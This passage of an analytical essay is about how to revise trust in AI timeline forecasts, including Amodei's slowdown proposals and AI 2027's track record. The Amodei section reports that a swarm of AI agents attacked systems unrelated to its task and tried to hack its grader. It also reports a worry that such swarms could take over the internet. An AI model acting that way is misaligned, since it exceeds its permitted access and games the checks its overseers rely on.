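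The same formula corrects forecasters whose predicted dates were too late. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had a slippage factor of 0.11 on the Millennium Prize Problem. With m at 0, the correction is 0.41, which would move their date for high-level machine intelligence from 2047 to about 2033. But an error that large is very unlikely if the standard deviations are right, which suggests that the one for individual forecasts should be higher than 0.6. At 1.2, the date moves from 2047 only to about 2041. Mathematics may also have been a special case, so the observer should use every settled question in the survey.

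The values 0.5 and 0.6 are only illustrative. Sarma and colleagues describe converting track records into weights for long-range forecasts as an open problem. They recommend frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, which would at least provide the data to estimate such numbers.

### Widening the spread

An observer who only moves the date will still be too confident. Suppose the forecaster says "three years" with an 80% interval of two to five years. Multiplying everything by 1.18 gives 3.5 years and an interval of 2.4 to 5.9. But the observer is unsure how biased the forecaster is, and individual forecasts vary a lot even without bias. Accounting for both, with the standard deviations above and one late arrival, widens the 80% interval to 1.4 to 8.8 years.

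This interval has a later median than the forecaster's own, but its early end is earlier. Missing by a year shows that the forecaster's dates are unreliable, and they can be wrong in either direction, so the miss doesn't justify concluding that nothing will happen for a long time.

### Doubtful dates and precaution

How much a later date should change what people do depends on how the costs of acting are spread over time.

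Suppose a government in January 2027 expects AI agents that can attack power grids to appear at the end of either 2027 or 2029, and is considering two measures. Training inspectors costs $1 billion once and takes three years, and each year of training prevents a third of $12 billion in expected damage. Keeping backup power stations on standby works immediately, costs $3 billion a year and prevents a separate $5 billion in expected damage. These are the total costs, including the damage that isn't prevented:

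| What the government does | Agents come at the end of 2027 | Agents come at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Starts training inspectors now | $9 billion | $1 billion |
| Starts training in January 2029 | $12 billion | $9 billion |
| Pays for standby from now on | $3 billion | $9 billion |
| Pays for standby only from January 2029 | $5 billion | $3 billion |

The government should start training inspectors now whichever date is right. The later date makes the training more valuable, because the inspectors will have finished it by then. Even if the government thought the agents had a one-in-ten chance of ever coming, and not before 2029, the training would prevent $1.2 billion in expected damage and cost $1 billion.

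Paying for the standby in 2027 is worthwhile only if the chance that the agents come that year is above 60%, since $3 billion is 60% of $5 billion. If a forecaster's missed date lowers that chance from 70% to 40%, the government should cancel this year's standby and review the decision next year.

So doubt about a date matters most for precautions that cost money or cause delays every year and can start quickly, and least for those that take a long time to prepare. Taking a precaution against something that never happens may also make the public take the next warning less seriously, an effect the table leaves out.

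### Amodei's calls to slow down

Dario Amodei's 2026 proposals are a good test of the rule because he is asking for laws while his company's forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 is probably about to fail. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, how much of his case for slowing down would fail too?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He worried that in 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

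His November essay outlined a law, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quoted and assessed its main parts. They depend on the early date to very different degrees:

| Proposal or claim | What it mainly rests on | Discount if the date fails |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Agents have already misbehaved | Almost none |
| Mandatory risk assessments and testing | The same | Almost none |
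| A wait of perhaps 60–90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next | AI is already speeding up AI research, and may soon do it alone | Some |
| Slowing down now, not in a few years | Dangerous abilities are close, and current models are worth studying | Some |
| A swarm could take over the internet in 6–12 months | Continued fast progress | Most |

Like the inspectors in the power grid example, the evaluators need time to learn how a company works, and they would be useful whether powerful AI came in 2027 or 2029. The incident Amodei cites has already happened, so no future date can make it less likely.

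The 6–12 month estimate is a new forecast from the same company. If powerful AI takes 1.5 times as long as Anthropic forecast, multiplying the new estimate by 1.43, the correction for a repeated model, would give roughly 9–17 months. But Amodei wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of this, which may mean the early end of his distribution. He also wrote it after progress had sped up, so his model in September 2026 was probably not the one behind the 2025 date. METR's estimate of the speed-up is another reason to make the correction smaller.

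The waiting period is more like the standby. It delays every major new model, and it is more valuable the closer AI is to building its successors without people. Amodei wrote that AI can't do this yet but may be able to in the near future. An observer who doubts his dates should also doubt "near future", though METR's measurements are now better evidence on the timing than his forecasts.

Part of his argument for slowing down now doesn't depend on a date. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI might go wrong. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks an extra year or two spent studying them would greatly reduce the risk. That would be about as true if powerful AI came in 2029. The main weakness is that a year or two may be too short. Lifland thinks that making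 the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter than that. If Lifland is right, moving the date by two years changes little.

Lifland also modelled the effect of Amodei's measures. A 60–90 day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by a median of 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has committed only to an experimental wait of 14 days, which would delay such AI by about four weeks if the company continued it. A critic could reasonably say that these measures are too small for the danger Amodei describes.

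### Commercial motive

Many critics dispute Amodei's sincerity instead. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks argued that testing and audits are fixed costs that large companies can absorb but makers of small custom models can't. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), the Chinese newspaper Global Times alleged that the executives' real aim was to keep control of the market, and noted that their companies were still buying computing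 power and preparing to sell shares. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Under Bayes' rule, a speaker's motive matters because it changes how probable their statement would be if it were false. Suppose an observer gives a 30% chance that AI is dangerous enough to justify a slowdown, and then hears an AI company's chief executive say that it is:

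| The speaker | Chance of the warning if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | Observer's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is sincere and well informed | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Is equally likely to be sincere or commercial | 75% | 45% | 42% |
| Would give the warning for commercial reasons either way | 70% | 70% | 30% |

A commercial motive can make the warning worthless as evidence, leaving the observer at their original 30%. Nothing in the table takes them below that. To go lower, they would need a reason to think the chief executive is more likely to give the warning when it is false than when it is true.

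An observer can also look for evidence about the motive itself. In September, Sacks argued that AI companies didn't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). In November, Anthropic slowed down a little by postponing its next model. If the observer thinks a sincere company was three times as likely as a purely commercial one to do this, the odds that Anthropic is sincere triple.

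The size of that ratio depends on how much Anthropic lost by the delay. Amodei called the loss very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model suggests that the delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, but that measures the safety benefit, and a delay can hurt a company badly without making the world much safer. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work.

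The details of the plan are evidence too. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would probably ask for one federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and for protection from lawsuits if it complies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing against both. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for rules that exempt smaller companies not working at the frontier. But Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence while calling for caution, and says it doesn't always do the right thing when that is expensive.

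Lotz notes that the November essay came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. This timing barely changes the odds that the company was sincere. A company with commercial motives might have waited to announce a delay until it had sold its shares, but a sincere one might also have been unable to say much while it was selling them.

Amodei's motives also can't explain why other people agree with him. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow AI down if necessary. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has opposed a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026), so the Meta employees who signed weren't following their company's strategy. The signatures aren't 1,134 independent pieces of evidence, though.

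The critics have interests as well. Abril (2026), in *Anthropic CEO renews call for AI slowdown as Nvidia’s urges acceleration*, reports that the head of Nvidia is urging AI companies to speed up. Nvidia sells them chips, and they would buy fewer if they slowed down. *Global Times* is a state newspaper in a country whose AI companies compete with Anthropic. An observer who discounts Amodei's warning because of his motives should discount the critics' reassurances in the same way. Sacks's point about fixed costs doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and the observer can test it by checking which companies a bill covers.

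## How observers overreact and underreact

An observer who knows how far a missed date should move their beliefs can still overreact or underreact. Overreaction means changing a belief by more than the evidence warrants under Bayes' rule, and underreaction means changing it by less. If an observer gave even odds that the tax forecaster was calibrated, and then saw an "80% by January 2027" prediction fail, their trust should fall from 50% to 22%. A fall to 5% would be an overreaction, and a fall to only 40% would be an underreaction.

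The miss favours bias by a likelihood ratio of 3.5 to 1. Someone who drops from 50% to 5% confidence that the forecaster is unbiased has overreacted, because that drop would take evidence of 19 to 1. Dropping only to 40% is too little, since evidence of 1.5 to 1 would justify it. Someone who began at 10% and is now at 5% has also underreacted, because they should be at about 3%.

### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

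In 1992 the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed that overreaction and underreaction both come from a habit of attending to how striking evidence is and neglecting how reliable it is. Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, gives the example of a letter of recommendation. Readers notice how warm the praise is and give too little thought to whether the writer is credible.

Griffin and Tversky told people that a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, then asked how likely it was that the coin favoured heads, given the results of some spins. Under Bayes' rule, only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters, so five heads in five spins and 11 heads in 17 both make it 88% likely that the coin favours heads. People's typical answers were 92.5% after the five spins and 64.5% after the 17 (Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues, 2015, *Information Characteristics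 and Errors in Expectations*). The same people overreacted slightly to the small sample and underreacted badly to the larger one.

Suppose biased forecasters miss 60% of their dates and calibrated ones miss 40%. A forecaster who has missed five dates out of five looks much worse than one who has missed 11 out of 17, but the two records are equally strong evidence of bias, with a likelihood ratio of 7.6 to 1.

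Griffin and Tversky's results predict that observers will make too much of one famous miss and too little of a long, dull record. Suppose a calibrated forecaster's "80%" claims come true 80% of the time and an overconfident forecaster's come true 60% of the time. One miss favours overconfidence by 2 to 1, no matter how widely it is reported. A record of 65 hits and 35 misses favours it by about 260 to 1 if the claims are independent, though few people would be shocked by a 65% hit rate.

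The size of this effect is uncertain. Antoniou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 111 people, rolling real dice in front of them and paying them according to how their bets turned out. People still gave different answers for equally informative samples, but the average gap was 6 percentage points, compared with 21 in the original. After adjusting for risk aversion, the researchers found no overreaction, only different degrees of underreaction. So people will probably give a vivid miss too much weight relative to a long record, but it is less certain that they will give it more weight than Bayes' rule does.

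The gap may well be larger for AI forecasts. Everyone in the experiment saw all the dice, but most people hear only about a forecaster's famous failures.

A long record gets more attention when it all points the same way. *A model of investor sentiment* (Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny, 1998) describes evidence that share prices underreact to single pieces of news, such as a company's earnings, and overreact to a run of good or bad news. A forecaster who misses three dates in a row may therefore lose more trust than the misses justify, particularly if one mistake caused all three.

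### Weak and strong evidence

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) varied only how strong a single piece of evidence was. They told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. Each person saw one card and estimated how likely it was to have come from each deck. A spade is weak evidence if the decks are almost identical, and strong evidence if one is nearly all spades and the other nearly all diamonds.

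Almost everyone moved in the right direction. But people treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. The researchers measured strength as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and fitted this formula to the answers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The formula can be applied to some likelihood ratios that come up in judging forecasters:

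| Evidence | True likelihood ratio | Ratio people would act on |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly disappointing product launch (illustrative) | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| A miss by Anthropic, if it meant 25% and Redwood Research's view is the rival | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| A miss on a "50%" date | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| A miss on an "80%" date | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Two independent misses on "80%" dates, judged together | 12 | 5.8 |

People overreact to evidence with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8 and underreact to evidence above it, so they probably judge one miss on a "50%" date about right. The small errors at the top of the table compound, because small pieces of AI news arrive every day. Twenty items with a ratio of 1.05 each, all pointing the same way, combine to 2.7 to 1. Someone who treats each as 1.09 ends up at 5.9 to 1, and so moves from even odds to 85% instead of 73%.

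Augenblick and colleagues think people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence because they can tell which way it points but are unsure how strong it is, so they guess something in between. The researchers don't expect this pattern when people fail to notice the evidence or can't tell which way it points. In those cases people tend to underreact.

The same pattern held outside the card game. Basketball fans overreacted to a score in the first quarter and underreacted to one in the fourth, when it matters much more. Prices of options on the American stock market moved too much when expiry was months away, and too little or about the right amount in the last two weeks.

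Nobody knows the correct price of an option, so the researchers tested for overreaction by comparing how much beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell. For a Bayesian, the two should be equal on average. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, uncertainty is p(1 − p), and movement is the sum of the squared changes in p.

An observer can apply this test to AI forecasters. Suppose someone's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 50% to 70%, 40%, 65% and then 35%. The squared changes add up to 0.28. Their uncertainty started at 0.25, which is the most it could ever fall, and it has fallen by only 0.02 so far. The rule holds only on average, so one such series could be bad luck. If most forecasters' probabilities moved like this, they would almost certainly be overreacting to the news. Distant AGI dates are like options with months to run, because today's news is usually weak evidence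 about 2035.

### Deciding whether a trend has broken

After a missed date, observers often ask whether AI progress has slowed. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied this kind of question using bins of coloured balls. A computer starts by drawing balls from a mostly red bin. Before each draw, it has a small chance of switching permanently to a mostly blue one. Participants know this chance and the contents of both bins, and have to work out from the balls drawn whether the switch has happened.

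How strongly a blue ball suggests a switch depends heavily on the setup. If the bins are 60% one colour and 40% the other, and the chance of a switch is 2.5% per draw, a blue ball on the first draw means there is only about a 4% chance that the switch has happened. If the bins are 90% and 10%, and the chance of a switch is 20% per draw, the same blue ball means there is a 69% chance.

People responded mostly to the balls they saw and too little to how reliable the balls were as evidence and how often switches happened. In one experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball, and they should have started predicting blue once a switch was more likely than not. On average, they started when the chance of a switch was only 11% if the evidence was noisy and switches were rare, but waited until it was 90% if the evidence was precise and switches were common. In another experiment,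 29 of 32 people showed the same pattern individually, so one person can easily overreact in some conditions and underreact in others.

A disappointing new model is stronger evidence that AI progress is slowing if trends in AI break often and if one company's model reflects the whole field well. Someone who looks only at the model will probably be too quick to announce a slowdown when one release falls short of a trend that has held for years, and too slow to accept a change when several independent measurements agree on it and the field has recently adopted new methods.

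Massey and Wu's participants knew the odds of a switch, but nobody knows how often AI trends break, so observers may neglect the odds of a break even more. Practice doesn't reliably fix this. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) found that people improved with experience on average, but hardly improved at all in some of the 12 setups.

### Judging the forecaster and predicting the date

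After a forecaster misses a date, an observer has to judge how good the forecaster is and predict when the event will come. People seem to make opposite errors on these two tasks. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) gave participants the same information for both kinds of task. Participants underreacted when they inferred the hidden state of the world and overreacted when they forecast future outcomes.

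Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, report that earlier studies of economic forecasts mostly find overreaction, especially over long horizons, while laboratory studies of inference mostly find underreaction. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, present a model that predicts overreaction in complex environments, and AI can fairly be called one.

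If these findings carry over to AI forecasts, observers will keep too much trust in a forecaster who missed and also push the event too far into the future. In the tax example, the observer's trust might fall to 30% instead of 22%, while their median date moves to 2033 instead of October 2029. This is a guess, because the experiments used balls, cards and economic figures, but it is still a reason to check the trust and the date separately.

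### Experts who had been wrong

Forecasters also have to react to their own misses. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports almost 20 years of research on how well experts predict political and economic events. Borrowing terms from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock found that "foxes," who know many small things and distrust grand theories, forecast better than "hedgehogs," who know one big thing and apply it everywhere.

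Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds. Before an event, he asked them how confident they were in their own view of the situation, how likely the outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. These answers gave him the prior odds and the likelihood ratio, so he could use Bayes' rule to calculate how confident each expert should be once the outcome was known. After the event, he asked again how confident they were and compared how much their confidence had changed with how much it should have.

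Two reviews of Tetlock's book, Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* and LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, both report that after failed forecasts, foxes made 59% of the required change in their beliefs and hedgehogs made 19%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong. LeCompte adds that after successful forecasts, foxes made 60% of the required change and hedgehogs made 80%.

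Suppose an expert is 70% confident and a missed prediction should lower that to 40%. A typical fox would end up at 52% and a typical hedgehog at 64%.

The difference between hits and misses does more damage over time. Suppose a fox and a hedgehog both start out 50% confident and see equal numbers of hits and misses, each worth 3 to 1. The evidence cancels out, so they should finish where they started:

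| Evidence so far | Bayes' rule | Fox | Hedgehog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One miss, then one hit | 50% | 51% | 66% |
| Three misses and three hits, alternating | 50% | 53% | 86% |

The experts supplied the likelihoods themselves, so they can't object that Tetlock misjudged the evidence. But Collins suspects that many of their answers were off the top of their heads, with little at stake. Careless answers could explain why everyone updated too little, but not why hedgehogs updated four times as much after hits as after misses.

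These results apply most directly to AI forecasters who have one big theory, such as "more computing power will be enough" or "language models are a dead end", and less to those who publish probabilities and revise them every few months, as Lifland and his colleagues do. An observer with no stake in either theory should find it easier to update than Tetlock's experts did, but people who follow AI closely usually favor one.

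Foxes have their own weakness, which is giving detailed scenarios too much probability. Tetlock asked some experts to assign probabilities to many detailed scenarios for whether Canada would stay together or break up. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but according to Collins, they added up to 1.58 on average and to 2.09 for foxes. An open-minded observer may therefore overreact to a detailed story about AI, because each plausible step makes the whole story feel more likely.

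### False alarms

Officials often worry that people who hear too many false alarms will ignore the next warning. American tornado warnings are a good test of this, because about three-quarters of them are false alarms.

The evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people respond less to later warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 12–29% more expected deaths. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the share of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether residents took protective action. Residents' impressions of how often warnings were false also weren't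 correlated with the real figures.

Casualties reflect what people actually did, so they may be the better measure, although areas with many false alarms could differ in other ways. Either way, people haven't stopped listening to a warning system that is wrong three times out of four. That is reasonable, since a one-in-four chance of a tornado is high and sheltering takes only half an hour.

AI warnings are rarer than tornado warnings, take years to check and often come from people with a commercial interest, so a false one could damage trust more. The comparison still gives some reason to doubt that a few AI forecasts dated too early will make the public ignore every later warning. It also suggests that people won't track how often forecasters are wrong unless someone publishes the figures.

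### Forecasters who called it right

Observers can also overreact to a hit by trusting someone too much because they predicted something nobody else expected. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, tested this using the *Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey of economists and laboratory experiments. Economists who correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be worse forecasters overall, and the one with the most correct extreme predictions had the worst record.

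People who make many extreme predictions will get some right by luck. Suppose 90 careful forecasters and 10 reckless ones each answer 100 questions. A careful forecaster makes one extreme prediction on average, with a 50% chance of being right. A reckless one makes 50, of which 5 come true. Together the careful forecasters get 45 extreme predictions right and the reckless ones get 50. So the reckless forecasters make more than half of the correct extreme predictions, even though 90% of their extreme predictions are wrong.

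Tetlock similarly found, according to LeCompte, that hedgehogs' boldest predictions were wrong more often than right, and that no reasonable amount of extra credit for the bold predictions that came true made up for the ones that failed. More overconfident forecasters also tended to be more prominent in the media, so observers are most likely to hear about them.

A hit doesn't count against a forecaster, but it can mislead observers who don't see the rest of the predictions. An observer who discovers a forecaster through a famous hit should look for bold predictions that failed before deciding how much to trust the forecaster.

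The result may be weaker for AI than for economics. Extreme predictions about inflation usually fail because inflation usually stays near its recent level. AI has recently moved faster than most forecasters expected, so bold predictions of rapid progress have come true more often. But many of those correct predictions come from one accurate belief about the speed of progress, so they aren't independent.

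### Checks an observer can run

The simplest protection is to write down the likelihoods before the date arrives, as the two sides of a reputational bet would. People remember their own forecasts as more accurate than they were and other people's as less accurate, according to LeCompte, so likelihoods reconstructed afterwards are unreliable.

An observer could work out now how much to update on Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Suppose they read the prediction as a 50% chance, take Redwood's 6% as the rival view, and think the two views equally credible. If the date passes without powerful AI, their confidence in Redwood's view should rise from 50% to 65%. If powerful AI arrives on time, it should fall to 11%. If the prediction misses and the observer is 95% sure in July 2027 that Redwood was right, they have overreacted, unless they have learned something else in the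 meantime.

Observers should also judge rival forecasters by the same rule. The experts Tetlock studied often said that their own failed predictions had nearly come true, but according to Collins, almost none of them extended that excuse to people who had predicted the opposite. An observer can avoid this double standard by ignoring the direction of the error and comparing the probability each forecaster gave to what happened.

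An enthusiast who gave a milestone a 90% chance by 2026 implied a 10% chance of a miss. The AI researchers who expected a Millennium Prize Problem to take 27 years implied about a 7% chance of a solution within three years, if their forecast followed an exponential distribution. Someone who calls the enthusiast discredited and the researchers unlucky is judging similarly surprising outcomes by different standards.

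It also helps to ask what a hit would have done to one's trust. Before the date, the average of the observer's possible future beliefs has to equal their present belief, so

chance of a miss × fall after a miss = chance of a hit × rise after a hit

When the tax forecaster said "80%", an observer who gave even odds that the forecaster was reliable should have expected a 45% chance of a miss. A miss lowers the observer's trust by 28 points and a hit raises it by 23, so the expected loss and expected gain, weighted by their probabilities, are both about 12.5 points.

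Someone who says after a miss that their trust has fallen by 40 points should therefore have been ready to raise it by 33 points after a hit. If they would have called the hit a lucky guess and left their trust unchanged, the miss shouldn't lower it either. Likewise, loyal supporters who would have treated a hit as proof that the forecaster understands AI can't treat the miss as irrelevant.

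## AI 2027 worked through from start to finish

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* on April 3, 2025, with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. In March 2027 OpenBrain builds an AI that can do all of its coding. That AI speeds up research so much that by the end of the year the company has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at virtually everything. The story has two endings, one in which the companies race on and one in which they slow down.

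In early December 2026, the most important dates in AI 2027 are still a few months away, so the forecast can't have missed them yet. But observers can already compare it with 20 months of real progress.

### What the authors committed themselves to

The companion forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), defines the coding milestone exactly. A "superhuman coder" is an AI that can do any coding task in AI research that the company's best engineer can do. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as that best engineer, so an AI that wrote perfect code at twice human speed wouldn't count.

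Lifland said in the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, his median had moved to 2028. They kept the story in 2027 because that was still his modal year and because, as Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, it would have been "annoying to change". Alexander suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least as fast.

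The companion forecast contained much later dates for the superhuman coder:

| Forecaster, April 2025 | Median date | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch, a group of professional forecasters | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Lifland's median forecast for AGI, meaning AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was 2031, three years later than Kokotajlo's.

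People who remember the forecast as "AGI in 2027" treat a chance of about 20% as near certainty. If 2027 passes without AGI, a 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 and a 90% forecast gets 0.81.

Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed that no government or company would deliberately slow AI down. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted that they hadn't applied this assumption consistently in their later forecasts, and said that every forecast from then on would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible.

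### How the press made the delay look bigger

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his dates. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project objected that the coverage compared his old modal year with his new median, and got the new median wrong.

That figure came from a website where the group had published its latest model. The site showed the date the model gives when every input is set to its median, which can differ a lot from the median date. It also used Lifland's inputs by default, and Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did. So the articles were comparing Kokotajlo's most likely year with the output of a model that used Lifland's inputs.

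Even so, Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved later by two to three years. Perhaps nine months of that shift came from the nine months that had passed. The rest came from slower progress than he had expected and from a better forecasting model.

The mistake was still appearing in October 2026, when Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. Neither year was his median at the time, and by October he had moved his dates earlier again. A month later, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of Defense One that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Someone who followed only the headlines would have moved their estimate several years later and then several years earlier, much further than Kokotajlo moved his.

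### How far reality was behind the story

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, checked the scenario against its first nine months. For each numerical prediction they estimated a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the story. Their overall figure was 58–66%. They repeated the exercise in August 2026 and got 70–90%. These are some of the predictions, with the outcomes as the authors judged them:

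| In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
| Its revenue reaches $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| AI assistants that use a computer appear in mid-2025 but struggle to find users | Correct |
| The leader is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months |
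| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Roughly correct |
| China brings its AI projects together in mid-2026 and gives them priority | No sign of it |

The authors' largest error was about public attention. They had predicted how a survey question about AI would move, and the answers hardly changed.

Most of the qualitative claims about 2025 held up, but the authors conceded that some were easy to get right. For example, AI companies were already training models to follow a written specification when the scenario came out.

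Outsiders have also been struck by how closely events resembled the story. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) points out that in the scenario an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and that Anthropic reported the same about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The scenario also has the leading company working closely with the Pentagon. In reality the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the company's safety limits, and a judge later blocked the decision. Meanwhile, OpenAI expanded its own Pentagon contract. FutureSearch admits that a story is hard to score because nobody can count how many of its details were right. An observer should give such resemblances little weight unless somebody also lists the details that didn't match.

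### Whether to trust the authors' own grades

Forecasters who grade themselves have to make many small choices, and each one can change the result. In this case, the choices shifted the result by more than a year.

Seven of the 15 numerical predictions for 2025 were about computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%. The authors thought that gave computing power too much weight, so they averaged by category and got about 65%. They chose this less flattering figure and also published the equally weighted one, which is some evidence that they weren't grading to look good.

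The August grading deserves more caution. By then the authors had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions as out of date. That is normal, but the SWE-Bench score was one of their slowest results, so dropping it probably raised the average. One member of the team later suggested that public attention shouldn't count either, since AI doesn't improve faster when people notice it. This is a fair point about timelines, but it would have been more convincing if made before the prediction about public attention failed.

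Another choice was which forecast to compare against for the length of coding task that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the central path in the authors' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as shown in a graph they had shared, which contained an error. An observer should use 0.66 to judge what the public was told and 1.04 to judge whether the authors understood the trend.

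The most serious objection is that the average mixes measures that matter with measures that don't. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that progress on "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, was only 17% of what the authors had predicted. The scenario depends on uplift to turn good coding software into a takeoff. Second Thoughts argued that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centres. One of the authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's figure, and revenue is some evidence of usefulness.

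The 17% was partly due to a corrected starting point. The authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped researchers in early 2025, so actual progress started from a lower level than the scenario assumed.

### Turning a pace into a date

A pace multiplier is a slippage factor turned upside down, but an observer can estimate it before the event happens. Dividing the forecast wait by the pace gives the new wait. The scenario allowed about 24 months from publication to the superhuman coder, and about 33 months to superintelligence at the end of 2027:

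| Pace | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 41 months, September 2028 | 57 months, December 2029 |
| 0.65 | 37 months, May 2028 | 51 months, June 2029 |
| 0.8 | 30 months, October 2027 | 41 months, September 2028 |
| 0.9 | 27 months, June 2027 | 37 months, April 2028 |

At 65% of the forecast pace, the superhuman coder arrives about a year late. At 80%, it arrives six months late. "One month behind" can therefore be misleading, because the delay grows if the pace stays the same. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that the predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September. That is about six months of real time for five months of the scenario, or 83% of the forecast pace, which would make the superhuman coder five months late.

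The calculation assumes a constant pace. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they stretched the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, later than the table implies. But if AI speeds up AI research, the pace will increase.

By December 2026, at an average pace of 0.8, the world has covered 16 of the story's 24 months. The other eight would take ten months at the same pace, but only about six at a pace of 1.3. The faster pace would fit the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report on Anthropic. The scenario doesn't reach that speed-up until about five months later, and covering 24 months of the story in 19 is a pace of about 1.26.

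That calculation uses the measure that came out at 17% in February. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as Lifland and Jurkovic roughly assumed, overall progress would be about 1.45 times as fast, so 1.7 is well ahead of the scenario.

### Whether the 2026 speed-up is real

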